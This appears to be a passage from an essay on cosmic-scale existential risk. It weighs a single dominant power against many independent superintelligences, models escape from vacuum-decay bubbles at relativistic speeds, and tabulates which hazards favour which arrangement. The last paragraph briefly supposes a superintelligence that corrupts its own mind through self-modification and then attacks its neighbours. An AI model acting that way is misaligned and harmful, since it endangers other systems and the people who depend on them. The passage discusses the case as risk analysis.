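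A joint ban would partly recreate a singleton. If its enforcers could defeat any challenger, they would fit Bostrom's definition, even if they ignored everything else the settlements did. The advantage would be that a mistake in farming, medicine or the design of a mind would not automatically affect everyone. The ban would still cover only dangers that somebody had thought of.

### What distance can save

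If a ban failed, distance might still save some settlements. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that some civilisations could survive a hostile superintelligence elsewhere by cutting off communication, and that only a minority would need to succeed for there to be a large future. Cutting off communication could also protect against a harmful idea or a faulty software update, but not against a bubble of vacuum decay.

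Settlers can't escape a bubble simply by travelling fast in opposite directions. Under special relativity, probes leaving home in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light separate at only 94% of it, so a signal from one can still catch the other. A reader of Stone's post made this point to correct another, who thought that two probes moving at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed and be out of each other's reach. Escape depends on the expansion of the universe, which will cut off our small group of galaxies from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years, according to a comment on the same post.

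The 2026 essay *Destroying the universe* models what would survive if galactic civilisations could trigger vacuum decay. Settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed, and nobody coordinates them or enforces a ban on triggering decay. Each settled galaxy has the same independent chance of starting a bubble of decay. Bubbles grow at the speed of light but, like any signal sent today, can never get beyond a certain distance, called the horizon.

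In the simplest case, settlers also travel at the speed of light, and any galaxy that starts a bubble does so as soon as they arrive. Let N be the average number of bubbles expected within the horizon, and let r be a galaxy's distance from home as a fraction of the distance to the horizon. The galaxy's chance of survival is

exp(−N(1 − r²)/8)

With 100 expected bubbles, the home galaxy has about one chance in 270,000 of surviving, while galaxies at the very edge almost always survive because the bubbles behind them can't catch up. On average, 64% of galaxies survive with 10 expected bubbles, 11.5% with 100 and 1.2% with 1,000.

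Real settlers would travel more slowly than light, so they would need a head start. If each galaxy takes a time τ to trigger decay after settlement, the frontier can outrun the bubbles only if the settlers' speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is greater than

exp(−τ/t)

where t is about 17 billion years, the timescale of the universe's future expansion. With a delay of a billion years, settlers would have to average 94% of the speed of light, including stops. With a delay of 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross a large galaxy, they would need 99.9994%. If they are fast enough, the surviving fraction falls fairly slowly as the number of bubbles rises. If they are too slow, every settlement is within reach of some possible bubble, and the surviving fraction falls exponentially towards zero.

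The model probably makes escape look easier than it would be, because settlers would have to maintain almost the same extreme speed for billions of years. On the other hand, the model leaves out bans and monitors that might prevent the bubbles. A singleton could send out independent settlements as insurance against its own mistakes, but its orders could not reach any that outran its bubbles.

### Which hazards favour which arrangement

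The table compares a singleton with several independent powers, assuming that each is equally careful.

| Hazard | Safer arrangement | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A change that ruins one superintelligence's mind | Many | The damaged system does not endanger the others |
| A hidden design fault | Many | They use different designs |
| A mistaken policy or theory | Many | Some of them try something else |
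| An experiment rushed to beat a rival | One | The singleton uses the extra time to study the danger |
| Vacuum decay, if people understand how to trigger it | One, or many under a ban | The ban reaches every capable actor |
| A spreading hazard that nobody suspects | One | It makes fewer independent attempts |
| Hostile self-replicating machines | Unclear | Whether defence is stronger than attack |

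The conditions matter because a local failure can spread. A superintelligence that damaged its own mind might shut down, or it might attack its neighbours. Suppose there are 100 superintelligences, each with a 1% chance per century of ruining its mind, and one in a hundred of these failures produces an attacker that nobody can stop. The total risk is then about 1% per century, the same as for a singleton with a 1% chance of ruining itself. If more than one failure in a hundred produces such an attacker, the singleton is safer even from mistakes in self-modification.
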